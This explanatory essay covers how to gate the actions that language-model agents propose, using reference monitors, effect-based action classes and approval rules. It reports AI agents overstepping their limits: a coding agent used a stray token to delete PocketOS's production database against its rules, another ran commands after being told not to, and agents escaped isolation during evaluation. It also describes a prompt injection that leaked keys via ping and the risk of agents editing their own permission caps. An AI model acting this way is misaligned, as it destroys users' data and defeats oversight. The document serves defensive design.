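# Deciding which actions a language-model agent may propose and which ordinary code must build or release

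## Proposals, effects and the limits of instructions in a prompt

A language-model agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and read what they return. An online shop might give its agent tools to look up orders, write to customers, issue refunds and delete old records. The developer must decide how much of each job to give the model and how much to give ordinary code. A single job can be split between them, because a model can draft a refund, explain it and argue for it without being able to issue it.

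A proposal is an action requested in the model's output that has not yet changed anything outside the conversation. The effect is the change itself, such as money leaving an account or a row being deleted from a database. A designer can place a gate between the two, where something other than the proposing model allows or denies the action. Release is the decision that lets a proposal take effect.

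### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes how a request from the model becomes an action. For a refund at the shop, the steps would run like this:

1. The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name and a schema that describes the arguments it takes. The model never receives the code behind the tool.
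2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments: `issue_refund`, order 4417, £38.50.
3. The harness reads the name and arguments out of the reply and runs the matching code, which contacts the payment company.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model either writes another tool call, which returns the loop to step 3, or writes its final answer.

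Money moves only at step 3. Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same arrangement for its own models, with the developer's code taking "actions suggested by the model". If a harness received the call for £38.50 and discarded it, the shop's bank balance would not change.

The simplest harness runs every call as soon as it arrives, without checking it. Even then, milliseconds pass between the proposal and its effect, and a designer can add a check between the two.

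The exceptions include tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search and code execution. These have usually finished before the developer's software sees the response, so the developer can decide whether to switch such a tool on but cannot put a gate in front of each use. Broad tools cause a different problem. A refund tool does one kind of thing, but a shell tool accepts any command the computer can run. A harness that releases shell calls by tool name therefore releases every command, whether it reads a file or wipes a disk.

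### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database that customers depended on. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

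The founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also worked for everything else.

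The agent then sent Railway a single command-line request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the ID of the volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same place, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

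When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted two of its written rules, one against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not explicitly requested and one against guessing. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This is weak evidence about why the deletion happened, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards composes a plausible account from the conversation. It is better evidence that the agent had been given the rules, which Crane says match Cursor's documented prompt and his project's own settings.

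The rule about destructive commands names git, the version-control tool, but the agent deleted the data through a web request to a hosting company. On a literal reading, it followed that rule and broke only the one about guessing. Written rules are still a weak safeguard, because their author would have to foresee the form of every mistake. Even an exact instruction may fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a Cursor agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. He concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

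Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the call. The company's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, treated the request like one from any deployment script and ran the deletion because the token was valid. People who clicked "delete" in Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, down to a single project and environment. He says this token had the broadest access available, though he concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

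Railway keeps separate off-site backups against events such as a data-centre failure, and it restored the database on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway then changed the API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours and users can undo them. Because this change is in code, it applies to every caller regardless of any prompt. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, similarly called the incident "an access control failure" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*.

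The problem persisted in a newer model. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. We can't tell from two incidents how often this happens, because news outlets don't report uneventful sessions.

### Four causes and one gate

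Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a credential it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake and misjudge what an action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is a test one. In prompt injection, text planted in a file, web page or tool result steers the agent away from the user's task. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

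The PocketOS incident seems to combine overeagerness with an honest mistake. Anthropic's internal incident log includes milder cases. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. The shop's agent could confuse two customers called Ann Lee in the same way. It is also vulnerable to injection, since anyone who places an order can write in the delivery notes that company policy entitles them to a refund on their last ten purchases.

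Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, but that offers little reassurance now. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other organisations, discusses an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Agents got around their isolation, compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. They were pursuing evaluation tasks at the time, so the incident could be classed as overeagerness as easily as misalignment, which is a good reason not to build a defence that depends on telling the two apart.

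A gate does not depend on the cause of a proposal. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a £3,850 refund on a £38.50 order. The tool call contains the same characters whether the model misplaced a decimal point or followed a planted note, and a check comparing the refund with the order price stops it either way. "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action," Anthropic writes. The position paper likewise aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause", and does not count a proposal as a security violation if the system blocks it before execution.

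The cause of a bad proposal affects how robust the gate must be. A model making an honest mistake gets through a gap in the rules only by accident, but someone who plants an instruction can search for a gap, and a misaligned model might too. A gate that blocks mistakes well may therefore do badly against deliberate attempts to get past it.

### The reference monitor

Computer security specialists call this kind of gate a reference monitor. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that any of them might write a program to seize control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the reference monitor as an expert panel's answer. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. The list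 works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in each cell.

The panel required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody could know that it worked. Anderson showed how a contemporary Honeywell system fell short. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check for most of the time that the operating system was working for the user. The operating system itself could not serve as the checking mechanism because it had at least 200,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

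Saltzer and Schroeder stated the second requirement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it to start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed.

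An instruction in a prompt meets none of the three requirements. Any other text in the conversation can counteract it, and nothing ensures that it affects every tool call. Only the model applies it, and nobody can test the model completely.

Railway's API did check the request, and allowed it because the token permitted every operation. Anderson had noted that a reference monitor depends on other measures to positively identify every user at all times. The agent at PocketOS held a token that Crane had made for a different purpose, and to Railway a request with that token looked like any other.

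### What the theorems establish

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will never mistake data for a command. Developers do train models to ignore planted instructions, and a model that never made this mistake would need less guarding. But a model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the web page it has just fetched as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. The markers that show who wrote each part are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. Databases once had the same weakness, when text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Developers fixed this by sending commands and visitors' text through separate channels, so that the database handled the text only as data.

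Their first theorem applies when trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream, and only the content and the model's internal computation determine which is which. They conclude that, under those conditions, an attacker could write some text that would, "with non-zero probability", make the model behave as if the text were a trusted instruction.

That claim is weak because a language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some chance of being drawn, however tiny, so a non-zero probability of misbehaviour follows almost automatically. In a proof sketch, Bhattarai and Vu argue that an attacker who works in the same medium as the model can cross any boundary the model has learned, but they don't estimate how often this would happen or what resources it would take. They do not claim that every deployment will be breached or that trained defences never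 help.

Whether a small chance of success matters depends on its size and the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5%, a rate that Bhattarai and Vu do not find reassuring, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance after 14 attempts and about a 95% chance after 60. At one in a million, a thousand attempts give about a 0.1% chance. The shop could accept that risk for £40 refunds, but perhaps not for the deletion of its customer records. The theorem does not establish which rate applies. Assuming independence also understates the risk, since real attackers learn from their failures.

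A stronger reason for distrust is that persistent attackers have consistently evaded attempts to make models keep instructions and data apart, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The paper conjectures that they always will.

The first theorem does not cover the PocketOS incident, which involved no attacker and no planted text. A model that separated commands from data perfectly could still have deleted the volume.

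The second theorem concerns the gate. The model proposes an action from a fixed list of types. Deterministic code then computes a function σ(action, parameters, context), which returns "allow" or "deny". This code is ordinary software that contains no language model and gives the same output for the same input. A trusted component executes whatever σ allows. If the code implements σ correctly and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is off the list or denied by σ.

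This comes close to restating its own assumptions. It is still useful because it moves the burden of proof from the model to the policy program. Nobody can inspect a model and confirm that it will never follow a planted instruction, but an engineer can read a short policy program and trace every route to the payment company. Somebody has to do that checking, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example of each way it can go wrong.

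In one incident, Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but let `ping`, a network-testing command, run without it. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out as part of the internet address that `ping` looked up. The approval system applied its rule correctly, but the rule should not have exempted `ping`. In the OpenAI incident, the failure was incomplete mediation. Restrictions blocked the agents' direct connections to the internet but did not contain them, because they could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages and could make outside requests on their behalf.

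### Permitted harm and the two error rates

A gate with sound code and no way around it can still allow harmful actions. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which prevents actions that the user or context does not permit, from overall safety, which prevents all harmful outcomes. A person who may send email can send harmful email. Suppose the shop's gate allows any refund of up to £50 on a recent order. The agent could refund £49 to the wrong customer, or to each of four hundred customers, and the gate would allow every call. Messages are even harder to control, because code can easily check who will receive a message but can't easily check whether it is true. Railway's rules at the time also permitted the deletion at PocketOS.

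A designer therefore needs two numbers to measure how closely a gate follows what people want from it. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Anthropic calls these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, and notes that in practice the two trade off. A gate that denied everything would have a miss rate of 0% and a false-block rate of 100%.

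The two rates have different denominators, which matters when bad proposals are rare. Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 proposals a week and 20 are bad. A gate with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% stops 18 of the bad proposals and lets 2 through. It also stops about 100 good ones, so about 85% of its blocks are errors, and whoever reviews them will soon come to expect an error. Bhattarai and Vu propose a false-block rate below 5% as a target for their design. At the shop, a gate with a 5% rate would stop nearly 500 good proposals a week.

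Both rates also apply to fixed code. If a bad action means one that the rules deny, a gate that satisfies the second theorem has a miss rate of zero by construction. If it means one that the shop's owner would have stopped had she seen it, the £49 refund to the wrong customer counts as a miss, and the miss rate depends on how well somebody wrote the rules.

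## Listing the agent's possible actions and sorting them by effect

A designer starts by listing the actions the agent can take, because nobody can write a rule for an action they don't know about. It is better to build this list from the agent's tools, the credentials behind them and any other stored credentials it can read than from the operations its job requires. At PocketOS, a list based on the agent's job would have included a few routine operations in staging but not the deletion of a production volume.

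### Starting from credentials and tools

The two lists can differ greatly in length. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that logs in to GitHub with an older kind of access token that has the broad "repo" permission can use about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can write to any repository the user can open, even though the developer may have wanted only a comment on one bug report.

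Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer tools to any agent that connects. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent logged in to such a server can call every tool there without a separate credential check for each. The inventory therefore has to include tools that aren't in the prompt.

Agents also inherit powers from the machine they run on. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists keys and tokens left in the machine's settings, the right to run commands, network access and the ability to change shared databases. A designer can search more systematically by checking the nine places where *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) locates an agent's powers: files, the shell, the network, the browser, credentials, cloud services, code repositories, memory stores and physical devices. At the shop, checking the browser might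 reveal a session still logged in to a supplier's ordering site, which nobody had thought of as one of the agent's tools.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) concede in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft led by the non-profit MLCommons, that firms with a mix of old systems may find it hard to list every tool an agent can use. They recommend close scrutiny of any agent whose owner cannot produce this list. They also treat an agent's tools, credentials and environment as part of its identity, so a product with read-only access to a test system is a different agent from the same product with production credentials. The list therefore goes out of date whenever the agent gains a tool or wider credentials.

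### Recording effects instead of names

Each entry should describe a change in the world, such as "removes a customer's account and order history from the live database", rather than just name a function, such as `archive_account`. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tested a classifier with such a call, an "archive" operation whose argument asked for a hard delete. The software classified it correctly only because it used the effect and ignored the name.

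A developer's description of a tool is a weak substitute for reading the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) documents tools whose descriptions do not match what they do, and recommends that developers disclose side effects. MCP also lets a server's author mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though the standard's guidance is not to trust these marks unless they come from a trusted source. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools and found that the marks are common but too coarse to fully express, for instance, whether an effect is reversible.

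*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared the marks with its own register of tools, which grades each tool from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). The two disagreed on 118 of 481 tools, and for 61 of these the disagreement would have changed whether a person had to approve the call. It is unclear how often the marks were wrong, because the register is a draft. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its grades with an AI's help, only 75 of the new grades matched and most of the others were higher, so two careful people could well produce different inventories for the same shop.

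An action's effect can also differ from what its mechanics suggest. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a simulated office and shop in which every tool has a declared effect. Sending an email is classed as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message.

A single tool often needs several entries in the list. The shop's `issue_refund` can pay out £5 or £5,000, and a general `update_order` tool might correct a gift note, redirect a parcel or cancel the sale. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, assigns a risk tier to each call (the tool and its arguments), so a narrow read and a bulk export through the same tool can have different tiers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting the object, recipient, path and amount as well as the tool.

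When a tool call's class depends on its arguments, Waghmare and Sufi start from the tool's broadest effect and lower the class only when the code positively recognises a narrower form. If an argument is missing, the higher class stays. They don't treat a database query as harmless just because it begins with `SELECT`, the command for reading data, because it can also call functions that make changes. Such details are easy to miss. During their review, an AI assistant rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

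### Chen's seven classes

Chen, a specialist in risk management and insurance, treats each action as something to insure. Before an action runs, code sets aside a reserve against the loss it might cause, and the action goes ahead only if the reserve fits within a fixed budget. To do this for databases, refunds and airline bookings alike, Chen needed classes that did not depend on the business. The classifier uses five properties, which it reads from the tool's specification and never from the model's own account of what it is doing:

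- *M* is 1 if the action commits or transfers money, including coupons and store credit, and 0 otherwise.
- *ξ* is the amount, defined only when *M* = 1.
- *X* is 1 if the action binds a third party outside the system's control, such as the recipient of an email.
- *I* is the degree of change to stored data: 0 for none, 1 for pure addition, 2 for overwriting or removal.
- *R* is 1 if the system can reverse the change and 0 if it can't. It matters only when *I* = 2.

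The code applies the tests below from top to bottom and stops at the first one that fits. The cap is an amount of money that the operator sets in advance.

| Test | Class | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| *X* = 1 | `external_commit` | Pass the request to a human operator and pause |
| *M* = 1 and *ξ* is above the cap | `monetary_high` | Queue a draft for human approval |
| *M* = 1 and *ξ* is at or below the cap | `monetary_low` | Run the action |
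| *I* = 2 and *R* = 0 | `destructive` | Log the proposed operation |
| *I* = 2 and *R* = 1 | `modify_write` | Work out the change and record it without applying it |
| *I* = 1 | `additive_write` | Run the action |
| *I* = 0 | `read_only` | Run the action |

The safe default is what the code does when it does not release the original action. For three of the classes, the default is the action itself, so these actions run without using any of the budget. For the other four, the default is to record what the agent proposed. This is more useful than only refusing the action, because the shop's owner can review a log of 4,000 proposed deletions the next morning and approve the sensible ones.

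Third parties come first in the order because, Chen argues, code can put a price on lost money but cannot on its own withdraw an obligation to somebody else. A transfer that also notifies the supplier receiving it is therefore an `external_commit`, whatever the amount. The cap does not rise with the remaining budget, because large refunds would then be classed as small whenever an operator had plenty of budget left.

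### Ten operations at the shop

Hsu and colleagues grade actions into twelve classes by how hard they are to undo and how much they matter. The first six are reading (A1), analysing (A2), drafting for a person (A3), recommending (A4), writing internal notes (A5) and committing internal changes such as closing a case (A6). The other six are external communication (A7), bounded transactions such as blocking a card (A8), moving funds (A9), regulatory filings (A10), changes to access or infrastructure (A11) and delegation to other agents (A12).

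The table sorts the shop agent's actions under both schemes, with the cap set at £50. Where neither source has a matching example, the placement is a judgement.

| Operation | Deciding properties | Seven-class scheme | Twelve-class scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | *I* = 0 | `read_only` | A1 |
| Search the catalogue | *I* = 0 | `read_only` | A1 |
| Draft a reply | *I* = 1 | `additive_write` | A3 |
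| Send the reply | *X* = 1 | `external_commit` | A7 |
| Cancel an unshipped order | *I* = 2, *R* = 0 | `destructive` | A6, roughly |
| Refund £38.50 | *M* = 1, below the cap | `monetary_low` | A9 |
| Refund £400 | *M* = 1, above the cap | `monetary_high` | A9 |
| Change a delivery address | *I* = 2, *R* = 1 | `modify_write` | A5 |
| Delete old records | *I* = 2, *R* = 0 | `destructive` | No class named for it |
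| Edit its own permission rules | *I* = 2, *R* = 1 | `modify_write` | A11 |

The twelve classes don't depend on the amount, so both refunds count as irreversible movements of funds. Hsu and colleagues instead put spending caps among the controls around the agent. For anyone with PocketOS in mind, the lack of a class for deletion is a larger gap. A designer could classify deleting old records as A6, but the draft calls that class "semi-reversible", which is wrong for a deletion if no copy exists.

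The cancelled order shows a weakness in how Chen prioritises the tests. Chen, like Kovalenko and Redchych, lists cancelling a pending order as destructive. But if the customer has already paid, the shop's tool may return the payment in the same call. Then *M* = 1, and because the tests for money come before the test for destruction, cancelling a £30 order is classed as `monetary_low` and runs at once. A call that erased a customer's account and paid out the £5 of credit in it would also run. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by classifying each call by its most serious effect, and a designer who adopts the seven classes should do the same.

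Refunds are also hard to classify. Chen counts a change made through an outside company's API as binding a third party. Read literally, this would make every refund through a payment company an `external_commit`, although Chen's own examples put refunds in the monetary classes. It is also unclear whether an automatic email to the customer should affect how a refund is classified. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications when they grade a change, but acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. The shop can decide either way, as long as it writes the decision down and applies it to every tool.

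### Why permission changes need their own class

Suppose a line in the agent's permission rules file sets the £50 cap, and the agent proposes to change the figure to £5,000. The edit overwrites stored data, and the old value is easy to restore. It moves no money and binds no third party, so the classifier returns `modify_write`, as it does for a corrected postcode.

That answer is wrong because *R* concerns only the state of the file. Between the edit and its reversal, a £3,850 refund counts as small and runs without a check, and restoring the £50 cap does not bring the money back. The class is also lenient. When Chen replayed 30 recorded conversations from a public retail benchmark with gradually larger budgets, the code released `modify_write` before any of the other three charged classes.

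Additions get even less scrutiny. If the shop keeps its rules as rows in a database table, the agent could add a row that grants it a new permission. The new row overwrites nothing, so *I* = 1, and an `additive_write` runs with nothing deducted. Under the same definitions, creating a second agent with its own credentials is also a pure addition.

The problem does not arise in Chen's experiments, where the cap is part of a fixed contract outside the agent's control. It arises when a designer applies the seven classes to a complete inventory, which may well include a writable settings file. One could partly defend the scheme by setting *R* = 0 for permission edits, since their consequences may be permanent. That would move the edit to `destructive`, but it would not help with additions, because the classifier ignores *R* when *I* = 1.

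Hsu and colleagues handle this better. They call changes to access "irreversible and risk-amplifying" and delegation "amplifying", and place both at the top of their scale, above moving funds. In their sample profile, a coding agent may open a pull request (a proposed code change) but is prohibited from altering access controls or the branch protections that stop it from merging the change itself. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in R3, for which their suggested policy requires approval every time.

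The seven-class scheme needs one more test, applied before the others, to check whether an action changes what this agent or any other can do. This test should cover edits and additions to permission rules, credentials, spending caps, tool lists and the gate's own code, as well as the creation of new agents. A reasonable safe default is to record the request and change nothing.

### Open-ended tools

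A shell does not fit into any one class, because its argument can be any command. Chen had a similar problem with a tool that passes raw commands to a database. When the classifier treated the tool as a generic `external_commit`, a command to drop a whole table needed a reserve of only 230 units, so it ran under a budget of 500. The same deletion through the proper tool needed 1,000. Chen fixed this with code that reads the command and looks up its real class before setting the reserve, but the code covers only the database commands in the test.

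Shell commands are even harder to classify, because a command can run a script that the agent wrote several steps earlier, and its text then gives almost no indication of its effect. The coding guide in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) classifies any tool that executes arbitrary commands as destructive, along with tools that delete, overwrite, send or pay. Waghmare and Sufi similarly assign every call that their software does not recognise to R4.

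Treating every shell command as destructive is the right starting point, but most shell commands are harmless, so a gate that does this will have a very high false-block rate. A coding agent may have to accept some of those false blocks. The shop's agent has ten known operations and doesn't need a shell, so its designer can remove the shell from the list of possible actions.

### Harm spread over several calls

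A classifier that checks each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several calls. Chen's first version let an agent replace a $500 refund with ten $50 coupons, each of which was within the cap and so required no reserve. The revised version adds up what one customer receives from one merchant over a period. If that total is *E* dollars, the reserve is 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50. The ten coupons and the single refund now both require a reserve of 675, which the code calculates before it issues the first coupon. This total covers only one customer, so it would not catch a $49 refund to each of four hundred customers, and the shop needs a second total across all customers.

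Several agents can divide an action in the same way. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so no single agent can perform the whole action. They record the combined action as a separate entry.

Reading data can also be the first step in leaking it. The `ping` command in the Claude Code incident became dangerous only after the agent had read the secret keys. Once an agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's rule raises to R4 any call that can send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could identify the harmful call in 29 successful attacks. The rule would have paused all 29, while a plain division into reads and writes would have paused 18. The entire difference came from treating web visits as a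 possible way to send data out. The rule would have added only nine pauses across 1,209 ordinary runs, for a total of 1,904 instead of 1,895.

### Reversibility that depends on backups and other people

Both *R* and the twelve-class grading depend on somebody knowing whether an action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action, but the same deletion could be undone if there were a backup.

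Exact restoration requires more than a backup. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the actor must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. At PocketOS, Railway's off-site copy met the first condition. The deletion failed the second because Crane had to wait for Railway to restore the data. It failed the third because the missing bookings had already affected customers.

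Restoring the old state can also do damage. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, another person then edited it, and the researchers undid the agent's change by restoring the saved copy. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that merged the versions preserved that person's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. If the shop restored last night's database to recover one deleted customer record, it would lose today's orders.

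Restoring a backup cannot undo what other people do in response to an action. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. At the shop, the agent might cancel an order by mistake and release the last lamp in stock. If another customer then buys the lamp, reinstating the order does not bring it back. An address change can be corrected in the database until the courier collects the parcel, but after that the correction no longer affects where the parcel goes.

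The inventory therefore needs to list, next to each class, the conditions it depends on. For old records, the entry might state that nightly backups are kept for 30 days, that the owner can restore single records from them without help, and that nobody outside the shop uses the records. If any of these facts changes, *R* goes back to 0.

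## Deciding who writes each action and who releases it

Once the inventory is complete, a designer has to decide for each action who writes the operation that will run and who releases it.

The model can write an action, code can write it from the model's choice, or code can write it without the model. The model writes the whole action when it composes an email or a shell command. For a refund, the model might only pick order 4417 and the reason "arrived broken", and code would look up the price and build the payment request. Code writes the action without the model when a nightly job selects records past their retention date.

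There are four ways to handle the release of an action. The harness can run the action as soon as it arrives, without a release step. Fixed rules can release it, or an approver can. The fourth option is to make the action unavailable to the agent.

Who writes an action and who releases it are separate choices. A model can write an email that a person releases, and code can build a refund that fixed rules release. At PocketOS, the model wrote the deletion and nobody there released it.

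Published scales often combine who writes an action and who releases it into one level of autonomy for the whole agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes four levels of human involvement, from a person reviewing every action to people only observing. A single level is too coarse for building a gate, because the shop's agent can search the catalogue unsupervised but should never edit its own spending cap. Hsu and colleagues note that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

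### Six criteria

Who should write and release an action depends on whether it can be reversed, how large the worst loss could be, whether a rule can recognise a correct action, whether the facts that rule needs exist as trusted data, how often the action occurs, and how much harm a delay would do.

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, used a shorter list for its own IT support agent. IMDA reports that Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer signs off before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which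 include production deployments and permission changes.

Reversibility and the worst possible loss need separate scores. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset can't take back any files the impostor copied in between. At the shop, a wrong refund loses at most the amount refunded, while a wrong deletion could lose the whole customer database.

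Fixed rules can release an action only if somebody can write down what a correct one looks like. In a design guide for its Agentforce software, Salesforce advises writing decisions as code wherever possible and leaving judgement and natural language to the model. In its bank transfer example, code checks the accounts, the amount and the transfer limit, and the model discusses the options with a customer who has asked to transfer too much. Fixed rules can also check refunds, because a correct refund goes to the card used for payment, does not exceed the price and has not already been made. There is no comparable rule for checking whether what an email says is true.

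A rule also needs facts that the agent could not have invented. The price in the shop's order database is trusted data, but a customer's claim that a vase arrived broken is not, even after the model has summarised it. Sometimes a person has to supply the facts. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the payroll, the human resources director declares before each monthly cycle which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total for the bank transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits, according to IMDA.

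Approvers are harder to use when requests are frequent or urgent. The shop's owner can read ten refund requests a day but not a thousand, and people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) works through agent designs for four industries. The agent for a telecoms operations centre has five minutes per alert, so it repairs low-severity faults itself and passes severe ones to people. The paper derives five "laws" from comparing the designs, one of which ties the choice of gate to how much the agent may do on its own. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but four designs produced with the paper's own method are not enough to establish them as laws.

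An approver also has to be reachable. IMDA suggests denying an action by default when nobody is available to review it, which works only if the action can wait. Deleting old records can wait a week, but changing a delivery address is useless once the courier has the parcel. Where reviewers can't keep up, tight limits in code may be safer than nominal approval. Hsu and colleagues similarly say that an agent with no approver but a tested way of stopping safely may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person.

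A designer can apply the criteria to each action in this order:

1. If the job does not need the action, or the action would change what an agent may do, make it unavailable.
2. If code can produce the operation without the model, let code write it alone.
3. If the job needs the model only to choose something, such as an order or a reason, have code build the rest. Let the model write the whole operation when its content is open-ended, as with a letter.
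4. If the action changes nothing outside the conversation and exposes no private data, release it without a check.
5. If a rule can recognise a correct action from trusted data, and the shop could afford the worst loss that the rule might miss, let fixed rules release it.
6. Send everything else to an approver. If there are too many requests or they can't wait, narrow the action until a rule can judge it, or make it unavailable.

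Huang and Zhou arrange their approval gate in a similar way. It applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and shows a person whatever is left. This order prevents a carelessly broad allow rule from overriding a prohibition.

### What to leave to the model

Models can usually be allowed to make plans, suggest operations, write drafts and explain them, because none of these has an effect until a person or program acts on it, though each can still contribute to a bad release.

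Approving a plan shouldn't release the steps in it, because the plan may contradict what the user wanted, or the agent may depart from it after approval. If the steps always come in the same order, IMDA considers it more robust to build that order into the workflow than to tell the model to follow it. For returns, the shop could make the refund tool available only after the warehouse has scanned the parcel.

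A reviewer can check the candidates a model suggests but not the ones it leaves out. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has agents that rank job applicants for human recruiters, and it trains users to expect the agents to sometimes misread unusual careers. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 names won't discover who else belonged there. If the shop's agent listed customers to compensate, the owner could remove those who didn't deserve it but wouldn't notice if a deserving customer was missing.

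A draft is easy to discard, but a reader may miss a wrong figure in it when the prose is good. At Bank of Singapore, agents read tax submissions, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Staff check the work after the agents assess the financial documents and also validate the result, which gives them a chance to catch a wrong figure before anyone relies on the memo.

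Explanations carry a subtler risk, because an approver may judge the explanation instead of the action. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex shell commands in plain language to the person approving them. IMDA reproduces an example in which the agent proposes to back up a database into a file with the day's date in its name. The explanation ends with an assurance that the database won't change and that "this is a read-only operation". That is true of the database, but the explanation gives the approver no reason to ask what could happen to the backup file. Under ordinary shell settings, a second run on the same day overwrites the first backup, and if that run fails partway, the good copy is already gone.

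CodeBuddy's explanation was probably an honest simplification, but a model following a planted instruction could write one just as reassuring. IMDA cautions that even a model's step-by-step reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. IMDA also suggests that approval requests include a confidence score, and the same caution should apply to that score if it comes from the proposing model. The approver needs facts that code has looked up, such as the order number, the amount and the number of records the command will remove. The model's explanation can appear below these facts, labelled as the model's.

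### What to withhold

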